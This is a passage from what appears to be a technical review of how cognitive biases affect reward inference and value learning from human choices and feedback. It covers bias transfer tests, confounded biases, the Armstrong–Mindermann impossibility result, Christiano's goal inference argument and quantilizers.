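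| Order of scores in task B, best first | Likely meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Imported and refitted about equal, then noise only | The bias carries over at its original size | Import it |
| Refitted, imported, noise only | The bias carries over, but its size changes | Refit; import only if refitting is impossible |
| Refitted, noise only, imported | The bias is present, but the imported size does harm | Refit, or leave it out |
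| Refitted and noise only about equal, then imported | No sign of the bias in this form | Leave it out |

In the last case, people may still have a bias that the formula fails to capture. For example, if people learned the odds by sampling, a model based on the outcomes they saw might succeed where a weighting curve applied to the true odds fails. A model that predicts choices better also doesn't necessarily infer values better, so the designer should use each model to infer the known values in task B and check which comes closest.

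### People who compare AI outputs

Few experiments have tested whether biases seen in gambles also appear when people compare AI outputs. Two chatbot answers usually come without stated odds, payment dates or amounts to win and lose, so the formulas for probability weighting, present bias and loss aversion often lack the inputs they need. Horter and colleagues suggest that loss aversion may also affect preferences between answers, but they cite Kahneman and Tversky's work on prospect theory as support and simulated the labels in their own experiments.

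Presentation effects are a more promising place to look. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) treat feedback collection as a survey design problem, and Horter and colleagues cite their work for the claim that framing, anchoring and insensitivity to scale can shape the preferences people express. Survey researchers have long known that the wording and order of questions change people's answers. If a comparison is a kind of survey response, a bias measured with one labeling interface may not hold for another, even when the same labelers compare the same answers.

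*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) gives direct evidence that the way a question is put affects how people answer it. In three studies, people compared short stretches of behavior. The researchers showed participants the quantities that the assumed human model depends on, trained them to choose as the model predicts, or reworded the question. All three changes significantly affected people's choices. Since the researchers were not trying to change what people valued, this suggests that the rule connecting values to choices depends partly on the interface. The participants were not comparing chatbot answers, however, so the effects may differ in size on that task.

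In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) varied how assertive language model outputs were and found that assertiveness distorted people's judgments of how many factual errors the outputs contained. Standard lists of biases drawn from studies of gambles would miss this one. A learner that treats people's judgments of errors as correct may reward a confident tone instead of accuracy.

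For AI feedback, designers can run the transfer test on pairs of answers whose relative quality experts have established. They can show some pairs in both orders, vary the wording of the question, and change an answer's tone while keeping its facts the same. Suppose labelers choose the answer on the left 55% of the time when two answers are equally good. If one system's answers always appear on the left, a learner with β = 1 will score them about 0.20 too high. Randomizing the order largely removes this error without a model of the bias. It doesn't remove the effect of tone, which is part of the answer, so designers have to measure that effect with the same kind of labelers, questions and interface that will produce the training data.

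## Modelling several biases at once

Each bias that passes the transfer test adds at least one parameter to the human model. A designer who includes several has to search a much larger set of models, and may find that different combinations of biases predict the same choices.

### The number of possible models

If a designer can include or leave out each of ten biases, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible human models. With thirty biases, there are about 1.07 billion. Each bias also needs a size. If each of the ten biases has five candidate sizes, including zero, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, bias settings. The learner has to try each one with each candidate reward function. With the 64 reward settings that Chan and colleagues used in their simulations, there are 625 million combinations. At a hundredth of a second each, checking them all would take about 72 days.

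These counts assume that any given biases can be combined in only one way. But thirty biases form 435 pairs, and the biases in any pair may interact. For example, Chan and colleagues' formula for optimism can be combined with loss aversion in more than one way. Suppose a bet offers an even chance of gaining or losing 1, losses count double, and the optimism parameter ω is 1. If optimism responds to the actual amounts, the person acts as though her chance of winning were 0.88 and values the bet at 0.64. If it responds to the amounts after loss aversion has doubled the loss, she acts as though the chance were 0.95 and values the bet at 0.86. Experiments on each bias separately cannot show which version is right.

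*What are biases anyway*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that the word "bias" covers different kinds of mathematical object. A discount factor is a single number, while optimism changes a set of probabilities. Other biases change which parts of a task a person considers. For example, *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) cites evidence that learned habits and visual attention affect the simplified picture of a task that people use for planning. No general rule exists for combining such different biases, so the designer has to choose a rule for each pair that matters.

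### Reducing the cost of the search

For a single choice between two gambles, the formulas give the choice probabilities immediately. Planning takes more work, because the value of a step today depends on the steps the person will take later, and her biases affect those too. Each time the learner tries a different discount factor or belief, it has to solve the planning problem again, because the value of every situation changes.

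*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys methods for doing this. The simplest starts with a guess at the value of every situation and applies the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values settle. Each round multiplies the error by roughly the discount factor, so making the error a thousand times smaller takes about 10 rounds at a discount factor of 0.5, but about 690 at 0.99. The number of situations also grows quickly with the number of features. If the learner divides each of six continuous features, such as position, time and money left, into ten levels, it has to value a million situations.

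With continuous parameters, a designer can avoid searching most of the grid. Several of Chan and colleagues' biases have a neutral value at which the bias disappears, such as ω = 0 for optimism. If all ten biases have one, a single model with ten parameters can replace the 1,024 separate models. Choice probabilities in the models that Rawat and Rust describe change smoothly with the parameters, so a program can find small changes that improve the fit and adjust the parameters step by step. If it takes 200 steps and solves the planning problem 11 times at each, once for the current setting and once for a small change in each parameter, it needs 2,200 solutions instead of the grid's 9.8 million. The search can stop at a setting that is better than its neighbors but not the best overall, so the designer should run it from several starting points. It also doesn't work directly for parameters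 that change in jumps, such as the number of steps a person plans ahead.

A sparse prior also saves effort, because it gives each bias a high starting probability of having no effect. Of the 1.07 billion models with thirty optional biases, only 4,526 contain three or fewer, and the learner can try those first. But the median person in Stango and Zinman's survey showed 10 of the 17 biases they measured, so it is more plausible that only a few biases affect choices in a particular task than that people have only a few biases.

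Approximate inference spends most of the computing time on parameter values that fit the data reasonably well. Rawat and Rust describe programs that improve their solution to the planning problem while they sample parameter values, instead of solving it completely for each value. Another method estimates choice probabilities directly from the data and uses them to calculate, once, how much of each kind of reward a person can expect in the long run. It can then test many reward functions with little extra computation. This is less helpful for biases in discounting or beliefs, because changing either one changes those long-run totals. For tasks in which people learn from repeated choices, *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) replaces the fitting problem with a convex approximation that has no misleading local solutions and can be solved efficiently.

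Rawat and Rust cite a recent method whose developers report speeding up estimation by a factor of up to a thousand. In a grid search with five sizes per bias, that speedup would allow only about four more biases, because each added bias multiplies the number of combinations by five. Models with continuous parameters can be much larger. Rawat and Rust describe a system for Google Maps that fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, although those parameters described people's route preferences rather than their biases. A harder problem is that the data may not be enough to distinguish one bias from another.

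### When two biases explain the same choice

Suppose a woman is indifferent between $60 now and $100 in a year, and values money in proportion to its amount. One explanation is that she discounts anything a year away by a factor of 0.6. Another is that she doesn't mind waiting but thinks there is only a 60% chance that the money will arrive. She may also discount by 0.8 and expect the money with probability 0.75, since 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. Any other pair of factors with the same product fits equally well. Asking her to choose between $30 now and $50 in a year would not distinguish these explanations, because they all predict that she will be indifferent again.

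A guaranteed payment separates the explanations. Suppose a bank she trusts already holds the $100 and will release it on the agreed date.

| Explanation | Least she would take now, no guarantee | Least she would take now, with guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.6, certain of payment | $60 | $60 |
| Discount factor 0.8, 75% chance of payment | $60 | $80 |
| No discounting, 60% chance of payment | $60 | $100 |

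Suppose a system manages her savings, and someone offers her $90 now in exchange for the guaranteed $100. The system should refuse if she only distrusted the original payer. In the other two cases, accepting would match what she would choose herself.

Economists have long recognized this problem. Andreoni and Sprenger (2012) note that time preference is difficult to study in isolation because the present is certain and the future is inherently risky. Cohen, Ericson and colleagues explain in *Measuring Time Preferences* that choices between earlier and later money partly reflect factors other than time preference.

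Doubt about the future can look like present bias. In *Strotz Meets Allais*, Halevy argues that people are disproportionately sensitive to certainty, which makes them favor the present because only the present is certain. For example, a person with no impatience might think that a promised payment has a 10% chance of falling through each month. If she weights probabilities by Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 curve, a one-month delay reduces the payment's value by 29%, while a second month reduces the remaining value by only 13%. A learner that ignores risk would estimate that she has a strong present bias. Chakraborty, Halevy and Saito (2019) later gave a complete account of how sensitivity to certainty and present bias imply each other when a person believes that only the present is certain.

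Probability weighting also limits what the learner can infer from the guarantee. A woman who doesn't discount and demands $100 once the payment is guaranteed may have expected it with probability 0.6, or she may have expected it with probability 0.79 but given that chance a weight of only 0.6. To find out which, the learner could ask her about gambles that pay out immediately at stated odds.

Rawat and Rust show how common such confounding would be if nothing restricted the explanations. In a task with ten situations and two actions, a person's behavior consists of ten choice probabilities, but Rawat and Rust count 211 unknown numbers in her rewards, beliefs and discount factor. A bias menu leaves fewer unknowns by replacing arbitrary beliefs with formulas that have one or two parameters. The learner can then find an answer, but it depends on those formulas being right.

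Researchers can sometimes estimate one quantity by making an assumption about another. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that assumed each server wants to win the game, and used the direction of their serves to estimate what they believed about their chances. They also cite a proof that, under suitable assumptions, observing someone in two environments determines her rewards up to a constant if actions have sufficiently different consequences in the two. The guaranteed payment similarly changes the environment, because it changes what will happen if she waits without changing what she wants.

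### Inferring preferences, beliefs and temptation together

In a small example of joint inference, Evans and colleagues (2016) inferred a walker's preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise from her walks to restaurants. To model hyperbolic discounting, they divided the value of a meal d steps away by 1 + kd, where k is the strength of the bias. A "naive" walker does not foresee that her preferences will change as she gets closer to a tempting restaurant, while a "sophisticated" walker does and may take a longer route to avoid it.

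Suppose that donuts are worth 6, k is 1 and the walker never errs. At the start, the nearest donut shop is three steps away and the café is six. She sets out for the café, so its value divided by 7 must be more than 6/4, which puts its value above 10.5. Three steps later, a second donut shop is one step away and the café is three. She turns off for donuts, so the café's value divided by 4 must be less than 6/2, which puts its value below 12. If k is 2 instead, the same walk implies a value between about 11.1 and 14. The preference inferred from her walk depends on the strength of her bias, so the learner has to estimate the two together.

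False beliefs add more possible explanations for a choice. Someone who takes the long way to the café may be avoiding the donut shop, but if her route passes a closed noodle shop, she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. The learner assigns a probability to each explanation.

Evans and colleagues compared the learner's inferences with human judgments in three experiments. In the first, 120 people had already seen the walker choose the café twice. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation for turning off at the donut shop, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation for the long route. In the second, 71 people wrote their own explanations without knowing anything about the walker's tastes or beliefs. For each walk, the same three types of explanation ranked highest among people and in the model, with false beliefs and simple preferences above temptation.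 A learner that considered only temptation would have missed the explanations people found most natural.

The learner had inferred a preference for the café with probability 0.59 from two donut meals and one café visit. In the third experiment, 50 people judged the same three choices, and 54% concluded that the café was preferred. The numbers are close, but 0.59 measures the learner's confidence, not the share of people who would pick the café. If every participant had thought the café was 59% likely to be the favorite, all of them should have picked it. With only 50 people, 54% is also consistent with an even split.

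These experiments show that the model's explanations are often intuitive, but not that they are correct, since the walkers were fictional and the judges could share the model's mistakes. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human judgment is a priority for later work. Another reason for caution is the proof in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) that when people discount hyperbolically, behavior generally doesn't reveal enough about the reward function to determine the best course of action. The restaurant model had an easier task because only a few places could have any value, as in the example with two prizes.

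### Biased users who look unbiased

A bias can also be indistinguishable from a difference in the world. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, analyze a user who repeatedly chooses among options without knowing how often each succeeds. A learner sees her choices but not their outcomes. The user perceives a success as a success with probability u, and mistakes a failure for a success with probability v. An option therefore seems to her to succeed at the rate

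perceived success rate = u × true rate + v × (1 − true rate)

Suppose two options succeed 80% and 40% of the time, u is 0.9 and v is 0.3. To the biased user, the better option seems to succeed at a rate of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.78, and the worse one at a rate of 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.54. An unbiased user whose options really succeed 78% and 54% of the time will make each choice with the same probability as the biased user, if both start with the same beliefs and use the same rule for choosing.

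The proof goes one round at a time. Both users begin with the same beliefs, so they are equally likely to pick each option. Whichever option they pick, they are equally likely to perceive a success, so their beliefs after any given experience are also the same. The same reasoning applies to every later round, so no amount of data on their choices can reveal which user is biased. In Biechy and colleagues' simulations, classifiers trained on up to 800 choices per user did no better than guessing.

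A learner that assumes the first user is unbiased can at best infer a gap of 0.24 between options that differ by 0.40. A stronger distortion can lead the user to favor the worse option. With u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, the better option seems to succeed 40% of the time and the worse one 60%.

The proof assumes that the learner cannot see outcomes. In the simulations, an observer who also saw the outcomes could gradually tell the two users apart. Designers should therefore record both what people chose and how those choices turned out.

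### When an intervention can reveal the bias

Biechy and colleagues also study confirmation bias, in which the user's existing beliefs distort how she perceives outcomes. She always recognizes successes, but the more confident she is in an option, the more likely she is to mistake its failures for successes. This can leave her permanently stuck with a bad option. In one simulation of 1,000 rounds, the biased user lost 17 times as much through poor choices as an unbiased one.

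An intervention can reveal this bias by making an option fail several times in a row. Suppose the user initially thinks the option succeeds 83% of the time, as if she had seen five successes and one failure. She thinks her two alternatives succeed 33% and 38% of the time. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased user's estimate for the option falls to 23%, so she will probably switch. A biased user who perceives every failure as a success raises her estimate to 95% and keeps choosing the option.

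Biechy and colleagues prove that this test can reach any chosen accuracy if the user is already confident enough in the option. With the beliefs above and a strong bias, the test correctly classified 95% of simulated users after 16 rounds when the observer also forced the user to keep choosing the option. When the observer instead made the option fail only if the user chose it herself, the test took 27 rounds, but an unbiased user experienced only about 10 failures because she soon stopped choosing it. As the bias became weaker, this gentler version stopped working before the forced version did.

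The test cannot reveal a fixed distortion with v = 0, because the biased user recognizes every forced failure and so makes the same choices as an unbiased user. When v is above 0, forced failures break this equivalence. With v = 0.3, the biased user would perceive about five of 16 forced failures as successes. But Biechy and colleagues have not established which interventions would reliably identify such a user, or how many rounds they would take. It is also unknown whether a learner could detect confirmation bias from choices alone, without intervening.

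Nobody has tested these procedures on people, who may respond to repeated failures by getting annoyed or leaving. Biechy and colleagues consider even 16 failures in a row too disruptive for ordinary use and say that developers should never fabricate outcomes. They recommend low-stakes tests with consenting participants and evidence the participants can check. The guaranteed payment is a better example for most designers to follow, because it changes the person's situation openly.

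### Adding one bias at a time

A designer can avoid most of the possible combinations by starting with the noisily rational model and adding biases individually.

1. Fit the noisily rational model to part of the data. Record how well it predicts the choices set aside and how closely it recovers any values that are known independently.
2. Add one bias from the shortlist and run a parameter-recovery test. Simulate people with known rewards and bias sizes, give them the same number and kinds of choices as the real participants, and check whether the learner recovers the numbers used in the simulation.
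3. If it cannot recover them, collect a kind of choice that separates the confounded parameters, fix one of them using other evidence, or leave the new bias out.
4. Repeat this for each remaining bias, then fit the versions that passed to the real data. Keep the bias that most improves both prediction and reward recovery, and check whether the biases added earlier are still useful.
5. Continue until no remaining bias improves both.

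The recovery test would expose the problem with the $60 choice. If the simulated person has a discount factor of 0.8 and expects payment with probability 0.75, the learner might return 0.9 and 0.67 on one run and 0.65 and 0.92 on another. Both pairs have the correct product of about 0.6, but neither run recovers the person's actual discount factor or expected probability of payment.

The choices set aside should include kinds of question that the learner has not seen. If they involve only more unguaranteed payments, all the explanations of the $60 choice will predict them equally well, but the explanations will differ in how well they predict choices about guaranteed payments. Andreoni, Kuhn and Sprenger found a similar problem in *Measuring Time Preferences* when they compared convex time budgets with a method based on lists of choices. Both methods did equally well on the data used to fit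 them, but the time budgets predicted other choices significantly better.

With ten candidate biases, this procedure takes at most 55 rounds of fitting after the starting model, compared with 1,024 for every combination. It can miss two biases that improve predictions only when they are added together. For example, optimism may hide loss aversion by making someone accept bets she would otherwise refuse, so neither bias improves predictions on its own. The designer should also test pairs that are likely to offset each other.

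The table shows how the procedure might end, with invented numbers.

| Human model | Log loss on choices set aside | Average error in known values |
|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.62 | $21 |
| Plus discounting | 0.57 | $13 |
| Plus loss aversion | 0.55 | $9 |
| Plus doubt about payment | 0.55 | $15 |

The designer should stop at loss aversion. Adding doubt about payment leaves predictions unchanged but makes the inferred values worse, because the learner cannot tell doubt from discounting. If the designer later collects choices with guaranteed payments, doubt would be worth testing again.

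## Whether a hand-written list of biases can support value learning

Designers who add biases to a model one at a time need some values they already know, to check whether each addition improves the inferred ones. They can find out how much someone values a bottle of wine or a delayed payment. Value learning is more ambitious. It means inferring human values well enough for a system to act on them beyond what people can do or demonstrate, for example by planning a city better than any human planner could. The argument against using a hand-written list of biases for this has four steps.

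1. A system that should do better than people has to know which parts of their behavior are mistakes, or it will repeat them. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, put this at the center of his argument.
2. Human mistakes are not a short list added to a rational core. Christiano doubts that describing them is any easier than describing all human behavior.
3. Better prediction does not show that a model has separated values from mistakes correctly. Christiano makes this point too, and Steinhardt and Evans illustrate it with examples. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, prove that behavior alone cannot settle the question.
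4. A menu that works in narrow tasks therefore gives no assurance in broad ones. Christiano thinks simple error models can work for driving from one place to another but probably not for running a company or setting good policies. *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, a post from the same online series as his essay, goes further and holds that people are so complicated that any specific model of their mistakes will be wrong.

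### The easy goal inference problem

Christiano isolates the difficulty with a thought experiment. A learner has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, and it must find any reasonable approximation to what she wants. He calls this the easy goal inference problem because the learner faces no sampling error, no unseen situations and no limit on how much it can search. He thinks the problem is still far from solved.

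Suppose the table describes a mayor who builds new roads and lets the old ones crumble. She may care little about old roads, or she may care about them but neglect costs that are years away. The table also covers what she would do if engineers showed her how much delay would cost. If she would still neglect repairs, both explanations remain possible. A system that predicts her perfectly and acts as she would will let the roads crumble too. To run the town better, it has to know whether her neglect of repairs reflects her values or a bias it should correct.

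This is why Christiano regards the model of mistakes as the main part of the problem rather than a refinement. Machine learning usually treats a more accurate model as a better one, but a perfectly accurate model of a person only allows a system to imitate her. He expects ordinary progress in AI to bring good predictions of human behavior and good imitations of experts, but not to solve the problem of how to model mistakes. A principled account of what the brain optimizes might not help either, because the most likely answer is something like reproductive success. Cognitive science could even show that the question has no well-defined answer.

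Christiano does not try to prove his claim about the complexity of human mistakes. The experiments on loss aversion and anchoring partly support it, since the size of both biases depends on details of the procedure that a short list would leave out. But a complicated bias may have little effect on a particular inference. Christiano still calls reward inference a particularly promising approach to AI safety, and thinks it could become a building block of a full solution if someone supplies the missing ideas.

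### Three explanations that fit any behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns her reward function into behavior, so it includes all her biases. They assume the learner already knows her behavior completely, which makes their problem a version of Christiano's. A pair (p, R) fits her behavior if p, given R, produces exactly that behavior.

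"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that any reward function can be paired with a planner so that the two together fit a person's behavior. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore the reward function and still produce the behavior. The paper then describes three pairs that fit anyone's behavior but give a system no useful information about that person's values.

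| Planner | Reward function | What a system would do if it maximized this reward |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she would do in each situation, 0 for anything else | Imitate her |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she would do, 0 for anything else | Avoid whatever she would do |
| Ignores reward and does what she does | 0 for everything | Anything at all |

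Sensible explanations of someone's choices also have opposites that predict the same choices. Suppose the café is worth one unit more to her than the donut shop. With β = 1, the noisily rational model predicts that she will pick the café with probability 0.73. It predicts the same probability if the café is worth one unit less and β = −1, which means she tends to pick the worse option. Designers exclude the second explanation by requiring β to be positive, an assumption that few people would dispute but that is not learned from her choices.

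A system without such an assumption can do great harm. Suppose that under one reward function the best available plan is worth 10 to her and the worst is worth −10, and that no other reward function has a wider range. The most she could lose from a bad plan is then 20. A plan worth 4 falls 6 short of the best, but if her true reward function is the negative of this one, the same plan is worth −4 and falls 14 short. A plan worth 0 falls 10 short under both functions, and no plan has a smaller worst case. Whatever the system does, she loses at least half of the maximum under some reward function that fits her behavior.

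A bias menu is one way to add the assumption that can't be learned from behavior, so this theorem does not refute bias menus. Armstrong and Mindermann make this point about the restaurant walkers in Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman's work. The learner in that work considered only six planners, none of which was designed to get the worst meal, so Armstrong and Mindermann find it unsurprising that it inferred preferences well. They don't mean this as a criticism, since every such study has to assume something. They call such assumptions normative because the assumptions concern what counts as a value or as approximately rational behavior.

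### What the simplicity result proves

Scientists often choose the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, the conference version of their paper, Mindermann and Armstrong ask whether that would help here. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

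A program that produces the simplest pair that fits the person's behavior can also produce that behavior, by running the planner on the reward function. A few more lines turn the behavior into any of the pairs in the table, so each of those pairs is at most slightly more complex than the simplest one. Reversing both halves of a sensible pair also takes only a few lines, so a sensible reward function and its negative are about equally simple.

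The proof requires a programming language in which these operations are short. Mindermann and Armstrong acknowledge that someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair is a single character, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. In an appendix, they sketch a proof that the simplicity rule still fails when it counts a program's running time as well as its length. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude the three pairs in the table, but other useless pairs would meet that requirement.

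The claim that the sensible pair is more complex than the useless ones is a conjecture, and this matters because a small difference in complexity can have a large effect. Under the standard simplicity rule, each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's starting probability. If the sensible pair were the simplest and a useless pair needed 20 more bits, the rule would favor the sensible pair by about a million to one.

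Mindermann and Armstrong give several reasons for the conjecture. A sensible pair has to specify the size of every bias in every situation, such as why anchoring affects the price of one product more than another. It also depends on judgments of rationality that vary between cultures and people, and even with the order of questions. Finally, people have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple procedure for inferring values from behavior.

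The first reason is weaker than it looks. It shows that a sensible pair is complex, but any program that reproduces a person's complex behavior must already contain the effects of her biases. Some of the detail may also follow from short rules. In experiments by Yoon and colleagues, for example, anchors had less effect on prices when most of the anchors were implausibly high. The variation in human judgments is better evidence. If people disagree about whether a choice is a mistake, a program must contain something beyond the choice itself to determine whether it is one. The long search for a procedure suggests that the problem is hard, as Mindermann and Armstrong say, but does not prove it.

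Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity remains a poor guide to the sign of the reward. A programmer modeling a person could represent pain as a negative number that she maximizes or as a positive number that she minimizes, and the two programs can be equally long. A system that took the numbers from the second program and maximized them would cause as much pain as it could.

### Accurate predictions and wrong values

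Most designers would notice that explanations like those in the table are useless, but Steinhardt and Evans describe more ordinary ways for a learner to predict people well and still misunderstand them. Their general point is that training rewards a model for predicting actions but never corrects the values it infers, because those values are never visible.

People sometimes make mistakes because they lack information. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes she knew the opening hours will infer that she wanted a walk. Someone who takes a drug that does not work may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want its side effects, and each explanation implies different values. If a third person keeps forgetting her passwords, a learner that is given only her keystrokes may infer that she likes resetting them. Forgetting is hard to include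 in a list of biases, because people forget some strings of characters and remember others.

Long-term plans cause a different error. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys the task will predict her behavior correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A model that includes her real goal but wrongly predicts that she will take two days off will be right on only 98. The model with the wrong values therefore scores higher on predictive accuracy, the usual measure. Steinhardt and Evans add that much of the available data makes such plans hard to detect. For example, a website may record a student reading course notes for months but not the exam or job she was studying for.

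They also give an example in which adding one bias to the list helps. Alice has nine days to write a paper and writes it on the last. Finishing early is slightly better, so a perfectly rational person would write it on the first day or not at all. After six days, a learner that assumed rational choice with random noise was very confident that Alice did not care about the paper. A second learner, which allowed for the possibility that she discounted the future hyperbolically, never reached that conclusion. This is good evidence that a short list can prevent a serious error when its author has guessed the right bias.

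Guessing is harder with Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed. He may be in denial about the risks or believe that he would always relapse. The theory that he values smoking accurately predicts his behavior across a wide range of situations, including hypothetical ones. Steinhardt and Evans still think that a system assisting Bob should not offer him cigarettes at random moments, because he may not value smoking.

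### A list that is too long and a list that nobody can check

These examples support two easily confused objections to bias menus. The first is that the list is too long. Thirty biases that can each be included or left out already allow about a billion menus, and false beliefs, forgetting and hidden plans add more. The second is that nobody could check even a complete list, because several different combinations of values and mistakes can explain the same choices.

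Designers can tell which objection applies by asking whether unlimited data and computing power would settle the matter. They would help in the case of the woman with the boring task, because someone could offer her a shortcut to her goal, and the model that assumes she enjoys the task would wrongly predict that she turns it down. More observations of Bob smoking would not help, because both theories can predict all of them.

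If the list is too long, designers can collect more varied data, search faster, or have a program learn the human model. None of this solves the checking problem. Even if a learned model predicts every cigarette Bob smokes, designers still can't tell from it whether he values smoking. The theorem of Hong and colleagues, which limits the reward error when the human model is nearly right, doesn't solve the problem either, because a designer would have to know the person's true reward function to calculate how close the model is.

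To check a list, designers need evidence or assumptions from outside people's choices. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking inside the person. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only four tens would beat. Bob bets confidently, and she matches his bet. She may want to win his money and be relying on the odds, which favor her. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and be taking his confidence as a sign that he has the four tens. Her decision fits both explanations, even though they involve opposite goals. If she were a computer program, its code could reveal whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But whoever read the code would need to know what each variable stands for, and nobody has equivalent knowledge of the human brain.

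Work from 2025 and 2026 addresses parts of the checking problem by adding other kinds of information. Biechy and colleagues (2026) show that the problem is not limited to artificial planners. Their example involves indistinguishable users, and a record of outcomes supplies the evidence needed to tell them apart. Methods that learn the human model from data also need outside information. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), for example, learns from examples with known rewards, so somebody must first supply the correct values. The tennis study that Rawat and Rust (2026) cite likewise depends on assuming that the players want to win.

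### Narrow tasks need only local error models

A designer can reasonably reply that most systems have narrow tasks. Inferring how much a driver cares about speed, for example, doesn't require a theory of human irrationality. Christiano agrees that a simple error model is good enough where people behave almost rationally.

Values are also easier to learn in narrow tasks because only a few things can carry a reward, which excludes most of the strange reward functions that would otherwise fit people's choices, and because designers can find out some of the values independently. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed the question people were asked instead of the model of how they choose. This approach needs no list of biases, but it requires control over how people express their preferences.

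This reply is convincing for a single task, but models of many narrow tasks don't combine into a model of a broad one. A system may have one model of how its user errs when she drives and another for when she shops. To decide how much she should spend on a safer car, it also has to weigh her safety against her money, and neither model covers how her errors affect that comparison. Commercial pressure is another problem. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* warns that if safe methods cannot exceed human performance, developers will probably use unsafe methods that can.

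### People infer one another's goals

The same theorem applies to people as well as machines, yet people usually agree that a man who locks himself out of his house in the rain did not want to be locked out. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. If so, designers might do better to write down those assumptions than to list biases.

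The list of assumptions could be fairly short. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) describes a model with three general kinds of mistake. People plan only a few steps ahead, so they may leave without their keys. They confuse a goal with a similar one. They also sometimes do something they had not planned. The hypothesis is that a learner using this model would better explain how people interpret one another's behavior than a learner that assumes perfect planning. Three kinds of mistake are much easier to handle than a catalogue of 188 biases. But, as with the restaurant walkers, agreement with human observers does not show that the inferences are correct.

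*Future directions for ambitious value learning* suggests other assumptions that a designer could encode, such as that regret is bad and that what people say about their values should mostly agree with what they do. These would help with Bob if he said he wished he could quit, but they would help less if he were in denial, because his words would then agree with his behavior.

*Anthropomorphisation vs value learning* points out that our way of reading motives depends on how humans evolved. It can fail badly with non-humans and sometimes fails with humans. Humans and aliens would misread each other, however much information each had. This dependence is less of a problem for a system that serves people, because the system should judge mistakes roughly as people do.

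The larger difficulty is that people do not always agree about what is rational, and a person's own view can change. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. Shared assumptions can settle the obvious cases, but a system that plans a city will also encounter cases in which reasonable people disagree about what counts as a mistake.

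### Avoiding catastrophe may take fewer bias models

A system does not need to know all of a person's values to avoid disaster. Almost everyone wants to stay alive and keep some control over their future, and no plausible degree of loss aversion or present bias reverses those preferences. The designer still has to assume that people are not trying to get what they least want, but this is one of the least controversial normative assumptions.

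The reply is weaker when the system has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a woman declines to pay $200 a year to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flood. If she acts on the true odds, her choice shows that the flood would cost her less than $200,000. But people who learn about rare events from experience often act as though those events were less likely than they are. If she acts as though the chance were 1 in 5,000, her choice shows only that the flood would cost her less than $1 million. A system that ignored this bias could accept far too much risk on her behalf. So the list of biases can be short, as long as the biases on it are right.

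Designers can also limit the damage from a wrong reward function by having the system optimize it less. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* describes quantilizers, which pick at random from the best-scoring few percent of some set of actions. Suppose one ordinary plan in a million is disastrous, and the inferred reward function mistakenly ranks those plans highest. A system that takes the top plan will cause a disaster, while a quantilizer that picks at random from the top 1% has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so. But the quantilizer also loses much of its ability to find plans better than the ordinary ones.

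Keeping the system uncertain about the reward function is not enough, according to the same post. Once the system has learned everything it can, it will maximize the average of the reward functions it still considers possible. That average is itself a single reward function and can be wrong in the same ways.

### Deliberation instead of a model of mistakes

Designers might not have to separate values from mistakes if they could find choices with fewer mistakes. Steinhardt and Evans describe a common proposal for doing this. People's decisions tend to reflect their values better when they have taken time, consulted experts or tried out the options, so a system could predict what someone would choose under those conditions and act on that prediction.

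Bob, for example, could spend a month talking to former smokers and trying a treatment, and then say whether he wants help to quit. The system would not have to determine whether denial, addiction or short-sightedness explains his smoking. Researchers could have some smokers do the same for a month, then compare their answers with the system's predictions. This makes part of the checking problem an ordinary prediction problem.

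The designer still has to decide what counts as good reflection. Whom Bob talks to and the order in which he hears the arguments may change his answer, and the designer cannot tell from Bob's choices which version of the month is the right one. The check also works only for reflection that somebody can carry out. Deliberation about the design of a city might take many people many years, and nobody could compare the system's prediction with the real result before acting on it. Steinhardt and Evans therefore consider turning these ideas into practical and safe algorithms an unsolved problem.

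## Learning the rest: data-driven models, mixed models and downweighting

Any bias that a list omits can distort the inferred values unless another method accounts for it. A program could learn from data how people's values produce their choices. A designer could also use psychological theory as one input to a larger predictive model, give less weight to choices that look biased, or change how people express their preferences. All of these still need some outside assumption about mistakes.

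### Learning the planner instead of assuming it

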